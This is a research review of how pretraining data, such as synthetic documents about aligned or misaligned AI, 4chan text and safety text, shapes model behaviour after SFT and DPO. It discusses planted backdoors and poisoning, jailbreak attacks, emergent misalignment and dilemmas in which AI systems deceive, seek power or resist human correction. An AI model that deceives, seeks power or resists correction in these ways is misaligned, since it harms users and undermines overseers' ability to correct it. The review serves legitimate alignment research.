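In the one failure, SFT and DPO directly trained the opposite of what the planted documents had encouraged, because HH-RLHF contains harmful requests with safe answers. Neither dataset is likely to cover a meaningless trigger string or the planted falsehood that California is larger than Texas. This fits the idea that post-training determines behaviour in the situations it covers and pretraining determines the rest, although four behaviours are weak evidence for a general rule. The failure also differs from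 the result of the earlier "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a hidden harmful behaviour outlasted safety training after being planted by fine-tuning a pretrained model on large amounts of malicious data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites this experiment and a 2025 one by Souly and colleagues as evidence that the effects of small amounts of altered text can survive SFT and DPO.

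 Both experiments tested only the text that chatbots write, so they leave open whether planted behaviour also lasts in agents that act through tools.

Planted documents are an extreme case because they repeat one narrow behaviour many times and ordinary post-training data rarely contradicts it. An alignment intervention is usually more diffuse and concerns behaviour that post-training is also meant to shape.

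### Four arms about the behaviour of AI

Tice and colleagues trained four main arms, each a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Two are the unfiltered and filtered arms described earlier. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. In the aligned-documents arm (called "supplemented" in the previous section), the documents describe AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations and explain why they rejected the alternative. In the misaligned-documents arm, the AI systems choose the harmful action. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. Six language models wrote almost 15 million of them.

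All four arms went through the same SFT and DPO stages, modelled on Olmo 3's. A few settings were unusual. The researchers list loss masking as off during SFT, which suggests that the models also learned to predict users' messages. They also limited DPO examples to 2,048 tokens, which kept 87% of the complete answers.

The test uses the 4,174 two-option scenarios from the previous section. Below, matched questions are those with corresponding synthetic documents, and held-out questions are those without. To check that the intended answers were clear to a capable reader, the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a far stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

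The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last four columns are for the finished assistants, under different system prompts.

| Arm | Questions | Base model | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | matched | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 |
| | held-out | 39.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
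| Filtered | matched | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 27.7 |
| | held-out | 21.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents | matched | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| | held-out | 40.1 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Aligned documents | matched | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| | held-out | 5.9 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 7.1 |

After post-training, the aligned-documents arm has the lowest rate in every column and the unfiltered arm has the highest. The aligned documents' advantage is 19 to 29 points, and it is almost as large on the held-out questions as on the matched ones. The standard errors are at most 2.3 points, but they measure variation across prompt wordings, not across pretraining seeds. An effect of 20 points is probably too large to be an accident of one run, but the filtered arm's 4-point advantage without a system prompt could easily be one.

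The aligned-documents arm was also slightly less capable than the unfiltered arm. It averaged 0.45 on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 0.49, and scored 0.55 rather than 0.66 on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning. Lower capability cannot explain its low misalignment rate, because more random answers would move that rate towards 50%.

The effect's survival is specific to this test. Tice and colleagues also gave the assistants the personality questionnaire TRAIT and found that post-training had removed most of the differences between arms in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The documents taught the models something closer to what an AI does in this kind of dilemma than to a general character.

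The team also tried two other sets of documents with good AI characters, and both did far worse than the scenario documents on the base-model test. One was a set of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and the other was a set of stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a newly invented token. The researchers suggest that most of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes dilemma. The scenario documents also resemble the test much more closely, which may account for much of their advantage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies how far the effects of such training extend.

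### The arm trained on misaligned AI

The misaligned-documents arm produced the result that is hardest to explain. On the matched questions, as a base model, it chose the misaligned action 6 points more often than the unfiltered arm. After identical post-training, it chose that action 8 to 16 points less often than the unfiltered arm, depending on the system prompt. On the held-out questions, the two arms tied before post-training, and the misaligned-documents arm chose the misaligned action 10 to 21 points less often afterward.

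Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. A model that has read many accounts of scheming machines may represent scheming more distinctly, so later training can suppress it cleanly.

Two other arms partly test whether early exposure is what helps. They received misaligned documents late, either in midtraining only or just after it, and finished at 44.6% and 45.7% without a system prompt, well above the unfiltered arm's 34.9%. This fits the early exposure explanation, but these arms also received only 500 million tokens of the documents, a tenth of what the original arm had, so the difference could come from the amount and not the timing. Nobody trained an arm with 500 million tokens spread over all of pretraining, which would separate the two explanations.

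Another problem is that this explanation requires the recipe to target the behaviour in question, yet the same researchers argue elsewhere in the study that Olmo 3's safety data is about misuse, such as dangerous information and toxic language, and has little to do with deception or power-seeking by an AI. Both claims could be true if SFT on refusals discourages bad behaviour in general. A simpler possibility is that the documents depicting bad conduct familiarised the model with the scenarios and with which option is bad, so SFT and DPO only had to make it favour good conduct.

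The arm's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. The researchers checked their setup and found no obvious mistake that would explain the drop. Part of the reversal may therefore have started in midtraining, where every arm first practised multiple-choice questions.

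Finally, the arm had its own full pretraining run, whereas the arms with late documents started from the unfiltered arm's checkpoint. Its data came in a different order, and the researchers say reshuffling may have caused some of the fluctuations in capability. Because each arm had only one run, a peculiarity of this arm's run could explain the reversal.

### Why the best arm got slightly worse

Misalignment in the aligned-documents arm rose from 9.2% in the base model to 13.2% in the post-trained model without a system prompt, although post-training is supposed to reduce it. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between their documents, which are about loss of control, and the recipe's safety data, which is about misuse.

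The unfiltered arm provides some support. Its rate fell only from 44.7% to 41.0% with the "AI assistant" prompt, the closest match to the base-model prompt, so the recipe did little for this kind of question. A mismatch explains why post-training failed to help, but the rate rose.

The other arms suggest that post-training generally moves the extremes towards the middle. The experiment had eleven arms, including the late-insertion arms and three that combined filtering with aligned documents. Without a system prompt, all six arms that began below 10% rose, all four that began above 40% fell, and the filtered arm, which began at 30.9%, ended at 30.8%. One plausible cause is dilution, since about 4 billion tokens on other subjects would weaken any strong habit, good or bad. Floor effects also contribute in the arms that began near zero.

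Ai2's finished Olmo 3 7B, whose post-training used the same safety datasets, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without a system prompt. That is close to the rate for the aligned-documents arm, even though Olmo had no such documents. It did have reinforcement learning and about ten times as much pretraining text, and it scored far better on grade-school math (0.86 against 0.35 for the unfiltered arm). The comparison is not matched, but it raises the possibility that a stronger base model or a fuller recipe would close much of the gap the documents produced.

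### Adding the documents early or late

The late-insertion arms tested whether the documents work when added at the end of training. If they do, a developer can add them to an existing base model and try several versions without repeating the whole run. The "midtraining" arms were trained on 500 million tokens of documents during midtraining only. The "after midtraining" arms were trained on one billion extra tokens, half of them documents and half replayed from midtraining. The rates below are for the matched questions.

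| Extra documents | When added | Base model | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Aligned | whole run | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Aligned | midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned | after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Aligned, with filtering | whole run | 4.2 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
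| Aligned, with filtering | midtraining | 2.3 | 20.4 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| Aligned, with filtering | after midtraining | 2.8 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Misaligned | whole run | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned | midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned | after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

In the base models trained on unfiltered text, documents added later had larger effects in both directions. Post-training erased that ordering, so the base-model results alone don't show that the very end is the best time to add aligned documents. Among the six arms with aligned documents, the rank correlation between the base model's rate and the finished assistant's rate without a system prompt is 0.03. The base model's rate separates these arms from the rest but doesn't help to choose among them.

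Measured against the unfiltered arm, adding the documents after midtraining kept 91% of the benefit of adding them throughout when there was no system prompt, and 93% with the "AI assistant" prompt. This took an extra billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the base model's training. Adding them in midtraining kept 49% without the prompt and 73% with it. Tice and colleagues say that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit, which holds with the prompt but is borderline without it. If only recency mattered, midtraining should have fallen between the other two options, but it did worst. Either something else matters or results vary by several points between runs by chance.

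Filtering added little once the aligned documents were included. In the assistants, the filtered version did better in some cells of the table and worse in others, rarely by more than a few points. This is useful to developers because filtering at scale is laborious and also removes ordinary text.

Late misaligned documents had a lasting harmful effect. The arm that received them after midtraining was 28.8 points above the unfiltered arm as a base model and 10.8 points above it after post-training without a system prompt, so 38% of the gap remained.

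### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of why pretraining might outlast post-training. They call the effect elasticity and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. *Rebound* is the tendency of a more deeply aligned model to return to its pretraining behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction.

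The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a token probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit and one with probability 0.125 costs 3. The expected length of a text $x$ from dataset $D$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{k} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_0,\dots,x_{k-1})\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss in different units, so better prediction means better compression. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the encoded length divided by the original length.

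Ji and colleagues then consider a model with limited capacity that compresses three datasets together. $D_1$ is the large pretraining set, $D_2$ is the small alignment set, and $D_3$ is an even smaller set from later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is much greater than 1, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is much less than 1. Their main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

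Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalized compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". As someone adds fine-tuning data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. (The definition as printed, $\log M - \gamma$, would rise when compression improves, whereas the text treats a rise as a decline. The ratio is the same either way.)

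Such a ratio can arise, for example, if refusals follow harmful requests 10% of the time in pretraining text and 90% of the time in alignment data, and there is 100 times as much pretraining text.

1. With 1,000 units of pretraining text and 10 of alignment data, the best single refusal probability is $(100 + 9)/1{,}010 = 10.79\%$.
2. Add 1 unit of new data with no refusals. The best probability drops to $109/1{,}011 = 10.78\%$.
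3. The cost of encoding the alignment data rises by 0.0013 bits per request. The cost of encoding the pretraining text changes by 0.000013 bits, a hundredth as much.

The ratio of the two changes matches the ratio of the dataset sizes because the best compromise is already very close to the larger dataset. In this simple case, the fit to the pretraining text improves very slightly, whereas in the theorem both fits worsen.

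Ji and colleagues compare a model's training datasets to two springs in series, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches the stiff spring a little and the soft spring a lot. They tested this by fine-tuning aligned models of several types and sizes. Performance dropped quickly at first, then much more slowly as the models approached their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

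The theory has serious limits as an explanation of what survives SFT and DPO because it assumes that the model compresses all the data together, so the order of training has no effect. In the example, the jointly fitted model refuses only 11% of harmful requests, even though the alignment data is full of refusals. Real assistants refuse most of them after a comparably small amount of post-training, because the post-training comes last. Order also mattered in the timing results above, where half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end of training changed the base model more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. Data volume alone cannot explain this difference.

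The fast and then slow decline is also ambiguous, because a model that simply forgets its alignment training might show the same curve. To distinguish forgetting from a pull towards pretraining, a researcher needs models that differ only in their pretraining data, so that a return to pretraining behaviour would look different in each model.

### Harmless fine-tuning as a test

Tice and colleagues ran this test on the four arms, which are such models. They continued training the finished assistants on harmless data unrelated to safety, as companies often do to improve a model at a particular task.

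This benign fine-tuning can expose a difference that post-training has hidden. If SFT and DPO suppressed a tendency without removing it, two assistants may look equally safe, but further training on unrelated data does nothing to maintain the suppression. If the suppression weakens, each assistant drifts back towards its own base model and the gap reopens. The two stay level if post-training removed the difference. If elasticity holds, the misaligned-documents arm should drift from 26.9% after post-training towards its base rate of 50.8% and rise above the unfiltered arm's rate, while the aligned-documents arm should stay low.

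After post-training, the researchers trained the models further on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, in 1.86 million conversations, with the same settings as in SFT. Every arm stayed near the misalignment rate it had at the end of post-training, and the researchers report no sign of elasticity.

Their first draft had reported the opposite, but that result disappeared when the team repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mix. In the original test, after about 120 million tokens of similar data, the unfiltered and misaligned-documents arms seemed to return to their base rates, while the filtered and aligned-documents arms held steady or improved. This seemed to show that post-training only hides pretraining effects, but after the repeat the team concluded that they had mostly been reading patterns into noise.

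The new result is less decisive against elasticity than it appears, because the fine-tuning data was hardly new to the models. They had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and SFT, and the Python examples came from the Dolci set that supplied the SFT mixture. Such data may reinforce post-training instead of disturbing it, whereas the theorem assumes a third dataset distinct from the other two. A stronger test would use harmless data from outside the recipe. The models may also be too small, or pretrained on too little data, to show the effect, since Ji and colleagues found that elasticity grows with both model size and the amount of pretraining data.

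Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the base model's habits remained hidden in the misaligned-documents arm, because that arm's low rate after post-training lasted through as much further training as the other arms' rates did.

Harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, made all four assistants broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Tice and colleagues trained them separately on narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and the result held for all three. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted answers below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence as misaligned. When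 asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the assistant from the aligned-documents arm recommended absolute censorship.

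## Pretraining effects that appear or change sign only after post-training

A test on the base model can miss a pretraining effect or get its direction wrong, as with Tice and colleagues' misaligned-documents arm. They had not planned that result, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already tried to produce a similar reversal with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to detoxify

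Developers often filter abusive text out of pretraining data so that the model will not imitate it. Li and colleagues suspected that filtering also stops the model from learning to recognize abuse, which would make abusive output harder to remove later.

They pretrained models with the OLMo 1B design on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions, at six levels from 0% to 25%, and trained each mixture with two seeds. Because they held the amount of clean text constant, mixtures with more 4chan posts also contained more total text, up to 25.7 billion tokens.

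In the toxicity test, each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic endings. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean arm with the arm that had 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
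|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

As a base model, the 4chan arm was more toxic than the clean arm, by 8 points on one test and 15 on the other. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean arm. The difference after SFT is only about 2 points, and the researchers give no seed-to-seed spread for it, so it may be noise. After DPO the difference is 11 and 17 points. The other 4chan arms that went through DPO were also less toxic than the clean arm, with ToxiGen scores of 33.9 at 5%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Chance is unlikely to produce such a smooth curve on both tests.

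SFT used general instructions and code, and DPO used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI judge. Neither dataset was about toxicity. The same preference pairs made the model pretrained with 4chan text much less toxic, but left the clean model about as toxic as it was after SFT. The 4chan text was the only planned difference between the two models.

### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measured the overlap for concept $i$ as

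$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one. They call this quantity entanglement. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, the direction for medical language, then pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction, which damages unrelated text. With a smaller overlap, the same push does less damage.

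The researchers tested whether more data reduces entanglement in a tiny model that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. The lowest entanglement all twelve features could share is $\sqrt{(12-4)/(11\times 4)} = 0.43$, but in practice it was around 0.8. Features with few examples were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples brought their entanglement down to the average.

The evidence from the 1B models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head (one of the model's internal components). The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text, but the average gain was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The increase in the number of heads with very accurate probes is more informative. It is consistent with a clearer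 representation of toxicity, but probe accuracy does not measure entanglement, and the researchers did not test how entangled toxicity was with other concepts in these models.

Activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it generates text, is the closest test of the mechanism, since less entanglement should mean less side damage. Li and colleagues measured this damage as prediction loss on ordinary web text, which was 2.60 for the clean base model. Loss was almost the same for the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers had fitted their probes to ToxiGen's text, which may be why the advantage is much clearer there.

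They also attacked the models with strings of characters optimized to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. With so few prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the result is only suggestive.

Some of the DPO result may have a simpler explanation. Posts from 4chan look very different from C4's cleaned web pages, so the model could learn toxicity as a feature of one recognizable kind of document. Any training on polite, well-formed answers would then move the model away from that whole kind of document. Toxic remarks scattered through ordinary web pages, which are what developers usually have to filter, might not have the same effect.

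The finding may also be specific to toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text related to biological threats, suggests that it may not apply to precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing a subject from the pretraining data and then training the model to refuse questions about it. Filtering individual tokens made this refusal training work better, but filtering whole documents made it work worse. The proposed reason for the improvement is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic. The filtering method may therefore affect the result after post-training as much as the subject does.

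### Six models that differ only in their last pretraining text

Lu and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for DPO on 1B OLMo models, and as a side effect the models refused fewer harmful requests. They asked whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how much its refusal rate drops.

The "final window" is the 500 million tokens that differ between the six copies of OLMo 2 1B. All six copies then went through the same SFT and DPO with three post-training seeds. The p-values in the table come from comparing each arm's overall refusal rate with the safety arm's.

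| Final window | What it contains | p after SFT | p after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | educational web pages | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| DCLM | web pages chosen by a different filter | 0.424 | 0.014 |
| Normative | discussions of how AI should behave, preference feedback, surveys of users' values | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| Math | mathematical web pages | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Synthetic education | artificially generated teaching text | 0.456 | 0.590 |
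| Safety | harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, critiques and revisions | – | – |

The safety arm had 8.2 points more protection than the web arm, as calculated earlier. The DCLM and math windows gave no more protection than ordinary web text. The normative window gave slightly more on two benchmarks and less on the third.

Lu and colleagues describe the arms as matched after SFT, but the arms probably differed a little. Their F-test, which compares the spread between arms with the spread between seeds, gave 3.3 after SFT and 16.4 after DPO. With eighteen runs in six groups, a value above about 3.1 is significant at the 5% level. However, the web arm was slightly ahead of the safety arm after SFT, so this difference cannot explain the result.

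Differences in SFT can also cause such a mismatch between stages. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that score higher after SFT can end well below lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. This is another reason not to treat equal SFT scores as proof that two models will respond equally to the next stage.

### Content, repetition and order

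To test whether memorized refusal phrases could explain the safety arm's result, Lu and colleagues sampled 4,000 documents from each window and counted how many contained words from several categories. The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but protected refusal far less. They conjecture that refusal based on reasoning about harm is harder to erode than stock phrases.

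The synthetic education arm is difficult to fit into that account. Its window was not about safety, yet after DPO its refusal rate was indistinguishable from the safety arm's. It protected refusal strongly on XSTest, moderately on BeaverTails and weakly on AdvBench, and XSTest also contributes most of the safety arm's average. Perhaps both windows contain text that resembles an assistant's explanations, which would bring the model closer to its later role before SFT begins, but nobody has tested this. For now, the claim that safety content is what protects refusal rests mainly on the safety arm's consistency across the three benchmarks.

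Lu and colleagues built the safety window from safety preference data, red-teaming transcripts and similar collections, which developers normally use in post-training. It may be more accurate to call it a first round of safety training in document form.

That corpus has only 219 million unique tokens, so the model read it about 2.3 times to fill the window. To check whether repetition caused the effect, Lu and colleagues also trained an arm on a single pass. In this rerun, the average loss over the three benchmarks was 32.8 points for web text, 23.6 for the full safety window and 24.4 for the single pass, so the single pass gave almost all the protection of the full window.

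They then trained two arms on the same DCLM and safety text in opposite orders.

| Loss of refusal during DPO (points) | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, harmful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM first, safety last | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety first, DCLM last | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The average loss is 20.9 points when the safety text comes last and 35.9 when it comes first. Half a billion tokens of ordinary web text after the safety text removed its benefit, even though the 100,000 SFT examples that followed every window did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method early in a real training run.

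### Other post-training and another base model

The protection would be of little interest if it depended on one DPO run, so Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the web and safety arms with different post-training and with Pythia 1B, a model from another open family, which they forked at about 50 billion tokens.

| Post-training | Base model | Web arm loses | Safety arm loses | Share of the loss avoided |
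|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | OLMo 2 1B | 32.2 | 24.0 | 25% |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | OLMo 2 1B | 9.1 | 6.8 | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning, common divisors | OLMo 2 1B | 16.9 | 6.1 | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, Countdown | OLMo 2 1B | 18.2 | 10.5 | 42% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 58% |

For the reinforcement-learning runs, the researchers applied GRPO directly to the SFT checkpoints. In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. Both arms rose from near zero to similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but the web arm's refusal rate fell 10.8 points more. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, both arms reached about 40% accuracy, and the web arm's refusal rate fell 7.7 points more.

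In these runs, training on a checkable reward widened a pretraining gap that had been about 1 point after SFT. The AI Futures Project expects reinforcement learning to overwhelm pretraining, but it had in mind much longer and more varied training than the 4,000 arithmetic problems used in each run.

The Chatbot Arena run replaced the AI ratings with human votes from a public website where users compare models. Its 20,000 usable comparisons gave only about 160 training steps, against 469 for UltraFeedback, so refusal fell much less in both arms. Refusal went from 88.2% to about 81.4% in the safety arm and from 89.5% to about 80.4% in the other. The safety arm again avoided a quarter of the loss, but the loss was small, so the two assistants ended only about one point apart, a difference a user would not notice.

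Lowering the DPO learning rate from the main run's $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues report that both arms lost less refusal, that the safety arm still lost less than the other, and that the final refusal rates were close. Because the safety arm starts 1.3 points behind, the last two statements can both be true only if it lost at most a few points less than the other arm at the lower learning rate.

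The clearest reversal was in Pythia. The safety arm refused less than the web arm after SFT (79.6% against 84.3%) but more after DPO (69.1% against 59.0%). A researcher who picked the SFT checkpoint with the higher refusal rate would have ended up with the model that refused less after DPO. Because the arms did not start with equal refusal rates, Pythia is not a second example of two models that look alike and then diverge.

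The researchers looked for a mechanism but did not find one. DPO changed the weights of both OLMo arms by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so the safety arm had not simply changed less in training. Measuring the models' activations along the direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate the two arms either.

### The dose and the costs

The final window made up about 1% of the model's pretraining at the main fork. Lu and colleagues varied this share by adding the same window to later checkpoints and by adding a smaller window to the same checkpoint. Protection here is the average calculated before they removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

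| Tokens before the window | Window | Share | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | 0.5 |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | clear, smaller |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | near zero |

The 3.0-point result has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero. The earlier checkpoint showed a clear effect with the same share of about 0.1%, so the share may not be the only thing that matters. A later checkpoint is also a better model, which refuses more firmly after SFT and has less room to worsen on AdvBench. Neither experiment can separate the effect of the dose from the effect of how far along in pretraining the model was.

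If the effect depends on the share of training tokens, matching the 1% dose at 4 trillion tokens would take a window of 40 billion tokens, or more than 180 passes through the 219-million-token safety corpus. A window of that relative size is plausible, since Olmo 3's midtraining stage was 100 billion tokens after as many as 5.9 trillion, or about 1.7%. The effect could matter in practice, but only if a developer devoted much of midtraining to such text, and nobody has tested this at scale.

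One drawback of the protection is the extra refusal of harmless requests described earlier. This did not appear on Pythia, where the web arm refused 37.8% of such requests and the safety arm 37.7%. The OLMo safety arm also averaged 0.9 points lower on four capability tests (40.2% against 41.1%), mainly because of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, and this gap was already present after SFT. Together with the earlier finding that the arms' answers hardly differed in harmfulness, these results support a narrower claim than the one Lu and colleagues make for alignment in general. Safety text at the very end of pretraining made refusal last longer in a lightly trained 1B model, including where refusal was a mistake.

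Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last. This is sensible advice for anyone who publishes a base model for others to post-train, because one more window of web text easily removed the protection.

### A persona that shows only after SFT

The final-window gap opened during DPO and reinforcement learning. A gap can also open during SFT, if SFT draws out something that the base model learned but does not show. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which good pretraining data gave models ordinary abilities that appeared only after post-training. Minder and colleagues looked for the same effect in values.

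Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and governance. A language model from Alibaba then used it to write the first-person reflections, citing the relevant articles. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the pretraining text. Each one follows a special marker that later opens the assistant's answers in chat. Minder and colleagues intend the base model to learn a character with these values, and SFT to then make this character the assistant. They call the second step persona binding.

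Minder and colleagues trained five arms at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One arm was untreated, one was filtered, one had reflections throughout pretraining (the early arm), one had the same reflections only in the last stage (the late arm), and one had both. Post-training was one pass of SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations, 10% of them about safety, with no DPO or reinforcement learning. The same Alibaba model wrote the SFT answers, with the constitution in its instructions, so that the answers expressed the same character as the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this set SP-SFT, and "matched SFT" below refers to it.

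One test was ConstitutionEval, a set of 678 questions that each have four options, of which only one follows the constitution. Another was AIRiskDilemmas, in which the model chooses between two actions and at least one of them is risky, for example because it involves deception. These are the results for the 3B models:

| | Untreated arm | Early arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionEval, base model | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 |
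| ConstitutionEval, after matched SFT | 55.2% | 66.7% | 11.5 |
| Risky choices, base model | – | – | 2.8 |
| Risky choices, after matched SFT | – | – | 18.2 |

The base-model gap on ConstitutionEval is not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$), and the two arms stayed close throughout pretraining. A researcher who tested only the base models would have concluded that the 2.7 billion tokens of moral reflection had almost no effect.

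The base test may have understated what the model had learned. Minder and colleagues gave the base models the questions as plain text, but the reflections always followed the special marker, so the questions probably did not elicit the character who writes them. Asking the base models the same questions with the marker before the answer would show how much of the gap existed before SFT, and whether SFT created the difference or only made the base model's hidden character the default.

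The result also depends heavily on scale. At 1.7 billion parameters, the early arm chose the risky action only 2.2 points less often than the untreated arm, compared with 18.2 points at 3 billion. On ConstitutionEval it scored 37% and the untreated arm 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers conclude that small experiments may underestimate such interventions, which is plausible, but they trained each arm once, and their confidence intervals cover only variation between test questions. At 3 billion parameters, the arm with both early and late reflections performed about as well as the early arm, but this is not an independent replication because it continued from the early arm's checkpoint shortly before the end of pretraining.

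The advantage also varied by kind of risk, and was largest for deception, gaming a measurable target, seeking power and violating privacy. For corrigibility failures, in which an AI resists human changes to its behaviour, the untreated arm made the fewest risky choices. A character with firm values may be less willing to let people change them, although this is one category of several and the difference may be chance.

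### What happens with ordinary answers

To test whether the SFT set had to match the persona, Minder and colleagues made a second version with the same prompts but the original answers from the source datasets. They post-trained every arm on both versions and compared how much each arm gained from the persona-matched version.

On the dilemmas, the matched set improved the early arm much more than the untreated arm. Most of this advantage was absent with ordinary answers. It depended mainly on the wording of the answers, since using the pretraining marker in the chat template instead of the usual one had only a small effect. On ConstitutionEval and jailbreaks, the matched set improved the two arms by more similar amounts.

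At 1.7B, jailbreak attacks succeeded on average 35.1% to 43.7% of the time after SFT on ordinary answers, depending on the pretraining arm, and 13.9% to 19.4% of the time after SFT on matched answers. The difference between the two SFT sets was larger than the difference between any two pretraining arms given the same SFT set. Most of the improvement in jailbreak resistance therefore came from the SFT answers, and a model with no special pretraining could get it too.

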